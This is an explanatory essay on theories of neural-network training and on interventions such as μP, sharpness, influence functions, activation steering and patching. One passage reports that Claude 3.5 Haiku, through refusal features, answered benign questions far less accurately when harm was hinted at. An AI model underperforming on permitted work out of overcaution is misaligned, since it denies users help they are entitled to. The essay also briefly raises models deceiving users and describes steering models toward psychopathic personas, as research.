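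Most language models train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, so if n weights each move by η in a helpful direction, its activation changes by about nη. To keep that change the same size as the model widens, the learning rate for hidden layers has to shrink as 1/n. The embeddings don't need this correction because the network looks them up instead of summing across the width. If a developer widens a model 16-fold, from 256 to 4,096, μP divides the learning rate by 16 in the hidden and output layers and leaves it unchanged in the embeddings. It also makes the output layer's starting weights 16 times smaller, instead of the standard 4 times.

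### Tuning a large model by way of a small one

With μP, the best learning rate for a small model should also suit a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, explains this with a simpler problem. Suppose we add up n random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, then multiply the total by c. To get a typical result of 2, the best c is 0.2 for 100 numbers and 0.02 for 10,000. But c√n is 2 in both cases, so we can tune c√n on the small problem and reuse it on the large one. μP similarly splits the learning rate into a factor that depends on width and a constant that developers can tune on a small model.

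The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. Greg Yang and colleagues shrank the width to 256, leaving about 40 million weights, and searched at random for good settings. The search took about 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining the large model. With the settings copied from the small model, the large model reached a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 for a new run with the original GPT-3 settings. It did about as well on a range of benchmarks as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights.

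The team reported two flaws in this comparison. The new model used more precise arithmetic than the baseline, because training had kept diverging without it. The baseline also used a different form of attention by mistake. Some of the gain may therefore not come from μP.

The smaller tests are cleaner comparisons. On two translation tasks and on the language model BERT, training diverged when settings were copied from small models to large ones without μP, but succeeded with μP. For one translation model, searching for settings on a copy a quarter as wide gave a median score of 35.33, compared with 35.00 for searching on the full model with the same amount of computing.

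Not every setting carries over. Dropout and weight decay, which developers use to prevent overfitting, depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The best scale for the starting weights held across widths but not across depths. The method is useful only if the small model is wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's, but narrow enough to perform clearly worse, since otherwise the large model would be unnecessary. The experiments in *Tensor Programs V* show that such widths exist, but the theory doesn't explain why.

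### A good recommendation with doubtful reasons

Later experiments suggest that μP works partly for reasons other than those in its derivation. The derivation assumes that each update lines up closely with a layer's inputs, so that many small changes add up instead of cancelling. A 1 per cent change to a layer's weights should then change its output by roughly 11 per cent at a width of 128 and 45 per cent at 2,048. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this alignment in language models built like LLaMA and found that the assumption held only briefly at the start of training. After that, a 1 per cent change in the weights changed the output by about 1 per cent at both widths, so the wider network no longer needed smaller updates.

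μP still works because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth from the updates, and each update then changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If the width grows 16 times, μP divides η by 16, which would make these fractional changes four times too small. Multiplying λ by 16 avoids this by keeping ηλ constant. Kosson and colleagues found that, in models with up to a billion weights, the best learning rate transferred well across widths with this correction and poorly when λ stayed fixed.

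On this account, μP mainly acts as a learning-rate warmup, because it holds back the updates of wide networks only early in training. Kosson and colleagues tested the idea by replacing μP's scaling with a warmup that raised the learning rate exponentially from a very low value. Learning rates transferred across widths nearly as well, although the method needed some tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. A longer linear warmup did not work as well.

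Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, asked which parts of μP matter. They compared it with a standard setup in which every layer's learning rate falls as 1/n. The two differ in four ways, so they tested all 16 combinations in models of up to about a billion weights. Not lowering the embeddings' learning rate was enough on its own to match μP's transfer. When they lowered that rate in μP, training became unstable again.

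In one experiment, researchers changed the embedding learning rate partway through training. Lowering it early in a μP run left the final loss 0.1 to 0.2 higher, while raising it early in a standard run removed the instability. This is strong evidence about the cause, though each configuration had only one random seed and all the models trained on the same dataset.

The two explanations are compatible. Kosson and colleagues tested what happens without the smaller learning rate for hidden layers. Kalra and Barkeshli used that smaller rate in all their models and looked for other factors that mattered. Both results affect how far developers should trust μP, though neither makes it a bad intervention. Someone who relied on the original derivation would have no reason to adjust weight decay and could get poor results from a long training run. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*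 (2026) likewise notes that the method's benefits appear mainly early in training unless developers change the weight decay.

*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) extends the rules to networks that grow in width and depth together. For mixture-of-experts models, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) combines μP with a cube-root rule for training length, under which an eightfold change in length changes the best peak learning rate by a factor of two. Its width rules assume a fixed number of experts. According to *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), earlier studies had not settled how to transfer settings reliably to large models with more than 128 experts.

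Theory also supports a rule for adjusting the learning rate when the batch size changes. Simon and colleagues describe how researchers approximated training on random batches with an equation that includes a noise term. The equation predicts that a developer who makes the batches four times larger should quadruple the learning rate for ordinary gradient descent and double it for Adam.

### Sharpness and the learning rate

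μP covers how the learning rate should change with width. A different line of theory covers what the learning rate does to the network during training. It concerns *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss in the direction in which it curves most steeply.

For a loss with a single weight x, L = ½Sx², where S is the sharpness, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With a learning rate of 0.02 and a sharpness of 90, the multiplier is −0.8, so x crosses the minimum at every step but gets closer to it. With a sharpness of 110, the multiplier is −1.2, and x gets further away at every step. The boundary between the two behaviours is at S = 2/η, which is 100 here.

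Textbook theory advises choosing a learning rate η below 2/S, where S is the sharpness. In neural networks, though, the sharpness changes during training. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that in experiments with three architectures, each trained at several learning rates, the sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η and then stayed near that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell in the long run.

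Suppose a network has settled at a sharpness of 100 with a learning rate of 0.02, and a researcher cuts the rate to 0.01. The boundary moves to 200. The multiplier at a sharpness of 100 is now 0, so the jumping stops almost at once. The sharpness should then climb towards 200 if training lasts long enough and the sharpness still tends to rise. In the experiments at several learning rates, networks trained at lower rates settled at higher sharpness, which supports the new level.

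At the edge of stability, the learning rate η controls the sharpness S according to the equation S = 2/η, so a researcher who wants a flatter solution can raise the learning rate, within limits. In the textbook reading of the equation, the sharpness is given and the learning rate is chosen to fit it.

*Self-Stabilization* (2022), by Alex Damian and colleagues, explains what keeps the sharpness near the boundary. Let x be the network's distance from the centre of its back-and-forth motion, and u the direction of that motion. The gradient is then approximately

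$$\nabla L + x\,S\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S$$

where ∇L and ∇S are the slopes of the loss and the sharpness at the centre. The middle term produces the jumping. Because the last term contains the slope of the sharpness, moving against the gradient also reduces the sharpness. This effect grows with the square of x, so it is negligible for small jumps and strong for large ones. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the jumps shrink and the sharpness can rise again.

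### The averaged path of training

The individual jumps are chaotic, particularly when a network jumps in several directions at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged over them to get a smooth path, which they call a central flow. When there is one direction of jumping, the equation is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\nabla S\cdot(-\nabla L)}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}$$

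where w stands for the weights and σ² is the average squared size of the jumps. Cohen and colleagues chose the formula for σ² so that the sharpness stays exactly at 2/η.

For example, suppose a network has two weights (the numbers here are invented). Reducing the loss calls for a move in the direction (3, 1), and sharpness increases only with the second weight, with ∇S = (0, 2). Then σ² is 1, and the averaged path goes in the direction (3, 0), without the part of the move that would increase sharpness.

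Cohen and colleagues tested the equation on a vision transformer trained on some of the CIFAR-10 photographs with a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. From then on, the network's weights stayed close to the predicted path, while the predictions of the simpler equation without the sharpness term drifted further and further from them. The formula for σ² also matched the measured size of the jumps. They report similarly accurate predictions of the loss curves for several other architectures and for RMSProp, an optimizer related to Adam.

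These are demanding tests, because the equation has to predict the path of all the weights and not just the loss. But the derivation is informal, and it assumes, based on observation, that sharpness tends to rise and then levels off at 2/η. The networks were small, and the equation is less accurate at high learning rates. It also applies to training on the whole dataset at every step, whereas language models train on random batches. Similar behaviour occurs with batches, but the sharpness doesn't settle at the same value.

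Following the central flow takes more computation than training the network, because it requires the slopes of both the loss and the sharpness at every point. The simple rule S = 2/η is more useful for choosing an intervention. It is less clear what a developer gains by controlling sharpness. Simon and colleagues' open problems include how sharpness relates to learned features and to performance on new data.

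### Estimating the effect of one training example

Neither μP nor the sharpness rule has a term for the content of a model's output. To change a particular behaviour, developers usually change the training data. Hoogland (2025) argues in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that current alignment methods are ordinary training methods applied to different data. Training on internet text produces a general language model, and training on examples of helpful answers makes it more helpful. An equation that predicts how each piece of data affects a model's behaviour would therefore be valuable.

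Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate how a trained model would differ without one training example. If the model has N examples and has reached a minimum of the loss, removing example z changes the weights by approximately

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

where ∇ℓ(z) is the slope of the loss on that example and H is the table of curvatures of the whole loss. To find the effect on a behaviour, such as the probability of a certain answer, we multiply Δθ by the slope of that behaviour with respect to the weights.

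Suppose a model has one weight, θ, fitted to ten numbers by minimising half the average squared error. The best θ is their mean, say 5. If one of the numbers is 14, the slope of its error at θ = 5 is 5 − 14 = −9, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing 14 will lower θ by 0.9, to 4.1. The mean of the other nine numbers is 4.0, so the estimate is close and didn't require refitting the model.

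Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied influence functions to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They removed individual images from the training set, retrained a small network and found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. Larger networks rarely reach a true minimum, and retraining can produce quite different weights. Juhan Bae and colleagues found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that the estimates often match full retraining poorly. They better predict what happens when retraining starts from the trained weights and stays near them.

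In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues used approximate influence functions to estimate which training passages most increased the probability of a given answer in language models with up to 52 billion weights. In the smallest models, these passages often just shared words with the answer, while in the largest they more often shared its ideas. The estimated influence fell nearly to zero when the team reversed the order of two key phrases in a passage. They didn't retrain the large models without the influential passages, so the study doesn't test whether removing them would change the answers.

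In *LESS* (2024), Mengzhou Xia and colleagues selected fine-tuning examples to improve a model's performance on a chosen task. Their formula omits the Hessian, H, and scores each example by how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient for a few examples of the task. Models with up to 13 billion weights often did better when fine-tuned on the best-scoring 5 per cent of the data than on all of it. The intervention succeeded on a fairly specific ability, but it was tested only in fine-tuning, where the weights move less than in pretraining.

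### Running a response equation backwards

Influence functions relate data to outputs, but two networks can give the same outputs on the training data and still behave differently elsewhere. Hoogland wants to predict how data shapes a network's internal structure, using *singular learning theory*. This theory replaces gradient descent with an idealised learner that spreads its belief over many possible weights. Its central formula compares regions of possible weights by

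$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where n is now the number of training examples, L is the lowest loss in the region, and λ, the *learning coefficient*, is lower when more weight settings in the region do almost equally well. The learner prefers the region with the lower F.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a learning coefficient of 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50 (the numbers are invented). With 10,000 examples, F is about 1,192 for the simple solution and 1,461 for the complicated one. With 100,000 examples, F is about 11,115 for the simple solution and 10,576 for the complicated one. The preferred solution, which is the one with the lower F, changes from the simple one to the complicated one at about 43,000 examples. Hoogland acknowledges that real networks don't learn in this idealised way, and treats the formula's predictions as hypotheses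 to test on them.

Garrett Baker and colleagues used the same theory to measure responses to data in *Structural Inference* (2025). A *susceptibility* is the rate at which some internal measurement φ changes when the mix of training data shifts slightly. Up to a constant, it is

$$\chi = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi, \Delta L)$$

where ΔL is the change in loss that the new mix would cause at given weights, and the covariance is taken over a cloud of weight settings near the trained ones. If settings with a high φ would have a lower loss on the new mix, the shift should increase φ. The team can estimate this from one trained model, without retraining it for every possible mix.

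Researchers measured how individual attention heads in a model with 3 million weights would respond to more computer code, legal text and other material. The pattern of responses separated heads that had learned short common phrases from *induction heads*, which continue a sequence by copying what followed it when it appeared earlier.

George Wang and Daniel Murfet inverted the susceptibility calculation in *Patterning* (2026). If a table of susceptibilities χ gives the change in structure for each change in the data, its inverse gives the change in data needed for a desired change in structure. Suppose that adding one percentage point of code raises measurement A by 2 and B by 1, and that adding one point of legal text raises both by 1. Solving two equations shows that adding one point of code and removing one point of legal text would raise A by 1 and leave B unchanged. This is an attempt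 to achieve separability by calculation, since changing either data source alone would affect both measurements.

Wang and Murfet reweighted the training data of a small language model in this way and made its induction circuit form earlier or later. They also trained networks to judge whether brackets balance. A network can get every training example right either by checking that the brackets nest properly or by checking that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. They could influence which solution a network learned by choosing data according to the two solutions' learning coefficients.

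This experiment comes closest of those here to using an equation to control what a network computes. But the models were tiny, and the response equation is linear, so it holds only for small shifts in the data. Wang and Murfet also had to know both bracket solutions in advance to measure each one's learning coefficient. A developer wouldn't have a list of the algorithms a large language model might learn.

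### The dispute over learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see such work as the beginning of a science they call *learning mechanics*. It would describe training through a few aggregate quantities, as physics describes a gas by its pressure and temperature, and make numerical predictions that experiments could refute. They hope it will greatly reduce the need to tune hyperparameters, help developers design datasets and give AI safety research a firmer foundation. They also argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory could identify the variables that matter.

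Sceptics reply that the programme has mostly explained known results. They regard rules for scaling hyperparameters as its one notable practical success, and think engineers could have found these rules by trial and error or with a toy model.

Developers don't need the full theory of infinitely wide networks if they can get most of μP's benefit by fixing the learning rate of the embeddings or by starting training more gently. But Kalra and Barkeshli knew which four changes to test because the theory had identified them. μP has also spread beyond academic research. Kosson and colleagues report that several openly documented language models used versions of it, and that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4.

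The objection is about whether the research programme is worth the effort, and has little bearing on whether equations support intervention. A rule derived from a toy model is still an equation, as is a law fitted through trial and error. The calculation with the u's and v's takes a few lines and correctly identifies which learning rates to change and in which direction.

Sceptics also object that even if learning mechanics succeeds on its own terms, it won't recover the algorithm that a given network has learned, so it can't be used to audit that network. This objection is harder to answer. An auditor could know a model's width, learning rate and sharpness exactly and still not know whether it will deceive its users. Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology,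 and expect questions about meaning to need the last two. They think theory can still help by explaining why particular mechanisms form during training, and by establishing when a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's activations, as interpretability researchers often assume.

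## Experiments that change activations in trained networks

A developer can change what a trained network does without changing its weights, by altering its activations while it runs. Some researchers reduce the network's activity to a few variables and use equations to calculate how it will respond to a given change. Others look for the components that produce a behaviour and overwrite their outputs. Both groups change activations and measure the result, so we can compare the two kinds of explanation on the same task.

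### Fixed points in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and feeds its own activations back into itself, so it has a state that changes over time. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, write this as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x) = -x + J\,r + B\,u, \qquad r = h(x)$$

where x is the list of activations, r is a nonlinear function of them, u is the input, and J and B are tables of weights. With a thousand activations, nobody can tell from the weights alone what the network will do.

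Sussillo and Barak therefore look for *fixed points*, states in which F(x) is zero and the network does not change. The finger equation had two that mattered, and the slope at each alone showed whether the pattern would last. To find fixed points in a large network, they define q = ½|F(x)|², which is zero only at a fixed point. They start from many states that the network passes through and adjust each one to reduce q. The search also finds slow points, where the state hardly changes, and these are often good enough for the same analysis.

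Near a fixed point, the equation is almost linear, so a small displacement splits into independent patterns, called modes, that each shrink or grow exponentially. If every mode shrinks, the fixed point is an *attractor*, and the network returns to it after a small displacement. If some modes shrink and others grow, the fixed point is a *saddle*.

Their simplest example has two variables:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = (1-x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - x_2$$

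The system has attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at (0, 0). Near the saddle, x₁² is negligible, and g = x₁ + 0.73x₂ obeys dg/dt = 0.37g. The sign of g therefore never changes, and it determines which attractor the system reaches. From (0.1, 0), g is positive and the system goes to (1, ½). Lowering x₂ to −0.2 makes g about −0.05, and the system goes to (−1, −½), even though x₁ is still positive right after the push. We can use the linear equation to work out which pushes will change the outcome.

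### Pushing the state

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. A brief pulse of +1 or −1 on one of three inputs set the matching output, which had to keep that value until the next pulse on that input. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with a single growing mode. The other two had four growing modes and no obvious use.

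They suspected that the saddles decide whether a pulse flips a bit. To test this, they chose one transition and raised the pulse strength from 0 to 1 in small steps. The state passed closer to a saddle with each step until the pulse was strong enough to move it to the new memory. This supports their account of where the boundary lies, but they observed the state's path and did not test a threshold calculated in advance. *Taming the chaos gently* applies the same test to a 500-unit network trained by a different rule.

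Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, analysed networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. In one trained on Yelp reviews, about 500 fixed points lay along a line. Words like "amazing" moved the state towards one end and words like "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. Near the line, the update is approximately

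$$\Delta h_t = J_{rec}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{inp}\,x_t$$

where Δh is the distance from a fixed point, x is the current word, and the two J's are tables of slopes. The slowest mode fades over about 1,000 words and the next two over about 100. An average review has about 175 words, so by the end, the first word keeps about 84 per cent of its effect in the slowest mode and 17 per cent in the next two.

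Maheswaranathan and colleagues then set the network to states drawn at random from those it normally visits and gave it no input. Each time, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps, as expected if a line of attractors is always nearby. The linear equation also predicted each next state with little error on real reviews, but they restarted each prediction from the true state, so errors could not build up.

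The equation adds up the effects of separate words, so it can't handle "not good", where the first word reverses the meaning of the second. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) handles words like "not" by calculating new slopes at the state the network reaches just after reading them, which is away from the fixed points.

The mathematical justification is also limited. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites a theorem that a system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a fixed point if no mode is exactly neutral. A perfect line of fixed points has a neutral mode along the line, so the theorem doesn't cover it, though this seems to cause little trouble in practice. Fixed points also move when the input changes. In the networks studied in *Flexible multitask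 computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, each new input produces a different set of fixed points, so a prediction made for one input may be wrong for the next.

Pushing a network's activity can reveal differences from a model that observation alone would miss. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* compares a trained route-planning network with a hand-built model in a setting with two good routes. Undisturbed, both settled on the better route, and weak pushes had no lasting effect. A strong push towards one location on the other route switched the activity in both to that whole route, including parts the researchers had not pushed. When the push ended, the hand-built model kept the new plan but the trained network returned to the old one. The trained network therefore had only one stable fixed point in this setting, while the model had two.

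Neuroscientists face a harder version of this problem because they have to infer a brain's equations from recordings. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) reports that, in simulated systems, the inferred dynamics became more accurate with more interventions, especially when the interventions varied in strength and timing. The fitted model's success at predicting the system when run forward was a better guide to its accuracy than its fit to the recordings.

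### A law for steering

Researchers usually push language models without looking for fixed points. In *steering*, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations in one layer:

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

The direction v is often the average activation on prompts that show a behaviour minus the average on prompts that don't, and c sets the size of the change to the activations. A developer also needs to know how much the behaviour will change for a given c.

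Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derived a law for how activation steering changes a model's behaviour in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. The law also covers changing behaviour by putting N examples of it in the prompt. It uses *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the behaviour. Log-odds are 0 when p is 50 per cent and negative when p is lower.

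For steering, they assume that the model represents the behaviour along a direction, so that a simple linear classifier could read its log-odds from the activations. Adding cv then shifts the log-odds by an amount proportional to c. For examples, they assume that each one adds evidence but later ones add less, following a power law. Together these give

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,c + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

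where b is the starting point and a, γ and α describe how strongly the model responds. With invented constants of b = −4, a = 1, γ = 1 and α = ½, nine examples and a push of c = 1 give −4 + 1 + 3 = 0, which is a probability of 50 per cent. The table gives other combinations.

| Examples in the prompt | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% | 88% |

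The same amount of steering has a much larger effect on the probability when the prompt already contains nine examples, because the effects of steering and examples add up in log-odds, not in percentages. Under the law, steering can also replace some of the examples. The probability reaches 50 per cent with 16 examples when there is no steering, but with only nine when c = 1.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the law on five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements and measured how often its yes or no matched the persona. They fitted the law's constants using some values of c, then predicted the results for the others. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the number of examples needed to pass 50 per cent. The law did about as well on a model with 70 billion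 weights, and somewhat worse (0.87) on traits that the model already tended to show.

They interpret steering as changing the model's prior belief in a persona, and examples as evidence for that persona. But the equation is also an ordinary logistic regression with one nonlinear term, and it fits the data equally well under either description. Someone can therefore use it to choose c without deciding whether language models have beliefs.

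### Where the steering law breaks down

The law holds only for moderate pushes, with c between about −3 and 3 for psychopathy and the other two "dark triad" personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. Beyond that, the probability of a matching answer gradually returned to 50 per cent, even with many examples in the prompt. With the constants in the table, by contrast, the law gives over 99 per cent at c = 10 with no examples. A model that ignored the question would score 50 per cent, because "yes" matched the persona for half of the questions and "no" for the other half.

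Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a very large push moves the activations outside the range that ordinary text produces, and that the linear classifier is no longer valid there. The equation does not give the limits of that range, so a developer has to measure them, as with the pressure at which the ideal gas law fails.

Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini. The constants must be refitted for each persona and model, and they describe averages over many prompts. Most seriously for control, the law covers only the behaviour it was fitted to. Steering that makes psychopathic answers less likely might also make the model worse at arithmetic, and the equation has no term for this side effect.

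### Patching activations

In mechanistic research, the basic experiment is *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run into another. Suppose a model has to finish "After Rosa and Tom had lunch, Tom passed the bill to", where the right answer is "Rosa". Changing the second "Tom" to "Rosa" makes the right answer "Tom". Researchers record the activations on the first prompt, then run the model on the second and replace one component's activations with the recorded ones. If the model now favours "Rosa", that component carries information that affects the choice.

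Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, measures the effect as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{patched} - g_{second}}{g_{first} - g_{second}}$$

where g is how strongly the model favours "Rosa" over "Tom". If g is 3 on the first prompt, −1 on the second and 2 after patching (invented numbers), recovery is 0.75.

A *circuit* is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Asiaee measured recovery in GPT-2 Small for circuits of different sizes on this kind of sentence. Patching three attention heads gave 0.964, seven gave 0.959 and thirteen gave 0.972. The three heads copy a name into the output. Their recorded activations already contain the results of what earlier heads computed, so patching them nearly restores the answer whatever the earlier heads do in the second run. High recovery therefore identifies a good place to intervene, but doesn't show how the network arrived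 at the name.

Finding a mechanism can give precise control. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. They traced the drop to features for harm and refusal, which interact in the attention heads and stop the model from attending to the correct answer. Steering against a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. They present this result as preliminary, but it is a clear success for the mechanistic approach. The intervention itself has the form h + cv, with a negative c.

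### Whether attention can be changed surgically

Some philosophers doubt that experiments of this kind qualify as interventions. *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) discusses attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to an attention layer's output. These are activations that change with the input, unlike the weights learned in training. Developers had used them to show which words mattered to a decision. Two groups of researchers then found that they could often scramble the attention weights, or set a large share of them to zero, without changing the model's output.

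Grimsley and colleagues object that attention can't provide a causal explanation. They argue that an intervention is surgical only if the rest of the system stays constant, which is impossible here because attention depends on everything the earlier layers compute. They recommend looking for non-causal explanations of these networks, such as mathematical ones.

The objection fails for the same reason as Grimsley's broader claim about deep networks: overwriting the attention weights changes only values on the path to the output. If the output stays the same, the experimenter has learned that it doesn't depend on those weights for that input, at least for the changes tried.

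A better reason for caution is that attention weights in a layer normally add up to 1, so they can't vary independently. If three words have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, raising the last to 0.5 leaves only 0.5 for the other two. Another is that the rest of the network was trained together with its original attention, so scrambled values may be combinations that training would never produce, as Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter pointed out in reply to the scrambling experiments. These problems of separability and invariance also affect steering.

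### Testing a simpler causal model

Patching shows that a component matters, but not what it represents. *Causal abstraction* is a way to test a complete hypothesis about that. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher thinks that it first adds x and y. The hypothesis consists of two equations:

- S = x + y
- Output = S + z

The researcher also has to say which activations correspond to S. To test this, they run the network on 1, 2 and 3 but replace those activations with their values from a run on 4, 5 and 6. In the simple model S becomes 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the network outputs 6, the activations don't matter, and if it outputs 15, they carry z as well. The researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs and reports how often the network and the simple model agree.

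Swapping activations is a much harder test than comparing outputs on ordinary inputs, because any correct formula for addition would pass the second test. For example, a formula that adds y and z first gives the same sums as one that adds in a different order, but the two predict different results for swaps.

### Finding a part without gaining control

If locating a mechanism shows where to intervene, edits should work best where researchers have located the behaviour. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using facts stored in language models. Causal tracing, a patching method, disrupts the subject of a sentence, such as the name of a building, then restores activations one layer at a time to find where the correct answer returns. Developers of an editing method had used such results to choose which layer's weights to change.

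Hase and colleagues edited facts at many layers of the language model GPT-J and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that fact. The choice of layer explained about 95 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result explained almost nothing more. Many edits worked well in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

Tracing restores an activation that the model had already produced, while editing changes weights to produce an answer that the model had never given. Location may still be a good guide to which activations to restore, but the result shows that it isn't necessarily a good guide to which weights to edit.

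Conversely, an intervention can work even though the explanation behind it is wrong. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, 2023) describes how. Suppose a network turns an input x into three activations (x, 0, x) and computes its output as twice the second plus the third. The output is always x and comes entirely from the third activation, because the second is always zero and the first has no effect.

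Now a researcher patches only the direction in which the first two activations rise together, copying it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The patch must raise the average of those two activations from 0.5 to 2.5, so both rise by 2, and (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the researcher would expect if the patched direction carried x. But the patch worked by raising the second activation, which the network never uses without the patch, while the third stayed at 1.

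Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, and argued that it helps explain why Hase's edits worked in unexpected layers. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that even sensible explanations would count as illusions under Makelov's definition. Such a patch may be good enough for someone who only wants to change the output. But it relies on a route that normal inputs don't use, so there is less reason to expect it to work on untested inputs.

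Steering with interpreted features also has to compete with simply asking. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues tried to get two Gemma 2 models to bring a chosen concept into their answers. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, with a high score only if it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The averages were about:

| Method | Score |
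|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.89 |
| Adding a direction learned by training | 0.54 |
| Adding a difference between average activations | 0.24 |
| Adding a sparse autoencoder feature | 0.17 |

This result counts against both equation-based and mechanistic explanations, since prompting worked best and requires neither. But the comparison tests only one kind of control, and a developer may want to steer when the model or its user would work around a prompt. Bigelow and colleagues' law suggests that the two methods can be combined, because moderate steering can reduce the number of examples the prompt needs.

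### Several explanations for one behaviour

A mechanism would be a more reliable guide to new interventions if only one explanation could pass the tests. Take exclusive or, a function of two inputs that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

| | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A | x or y | x and not y |
| B | x and y | y and not x |
| Output | A and not B | A or B |

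Both algorithms give the right output for every input. But if x is 1, y is 0 and someone sets B to 1, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on functions like this so that they could search each network exhaustively. They found many different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and many of these circuits had more than one valid interpretation. Starting from a candidate algorithm didn't produce a unique explanation either, because different algorithms could pass the intervention tests when matched to different parts of the same network.

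Causal abstraction needs a mapping between the network's activations and the variables of the simple model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, some mapping will match any network to any algorithm if the mapping can be as complicated as needed. In one experiment, they used language models with random, untrained weights that couldn't do the "Rosa and Tom" task. They still found mappings to an algorithm for the task, and the models' outputs after activations were swapped matched the algorithm's predictions 100 per cent of the time.

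A complicated mapping can compute a variable that the network itself may not compute. If the activations contain x and y in any recoverable form, the mapping can decode them and add them, and x + y will then appear to be a variable of the network. Researchers usually prevent this by allowing only linear mappings. This restriction makes the test informative, but the result then depends on the assumption that networks represent concepts as directions. Bigelow and colleagues used the same assumption to derive the steering law.

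### Certified tests

Even with a fixed mapping, a fidelity score depends on which interventions a researcher tries and how many. Researchers often check the score as they go and stop when it looks convincing, which makes ordinary margins of error too narrow. Asiaee proposes replacing them with *confidence sequences*, intervals wide enough to remain valid however often researchers check the score. Researchers would also have to state in advance which inputs and interventions the score covers.

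Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and built simpler versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, Asiaee replaced some units' values with those from another image and checked whether the original and the simpler version still agreed.

| How the simpler version was made | Agreement with 10% of units swapped | Agreement with 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
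| Merging units by fitted linear formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keeping units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

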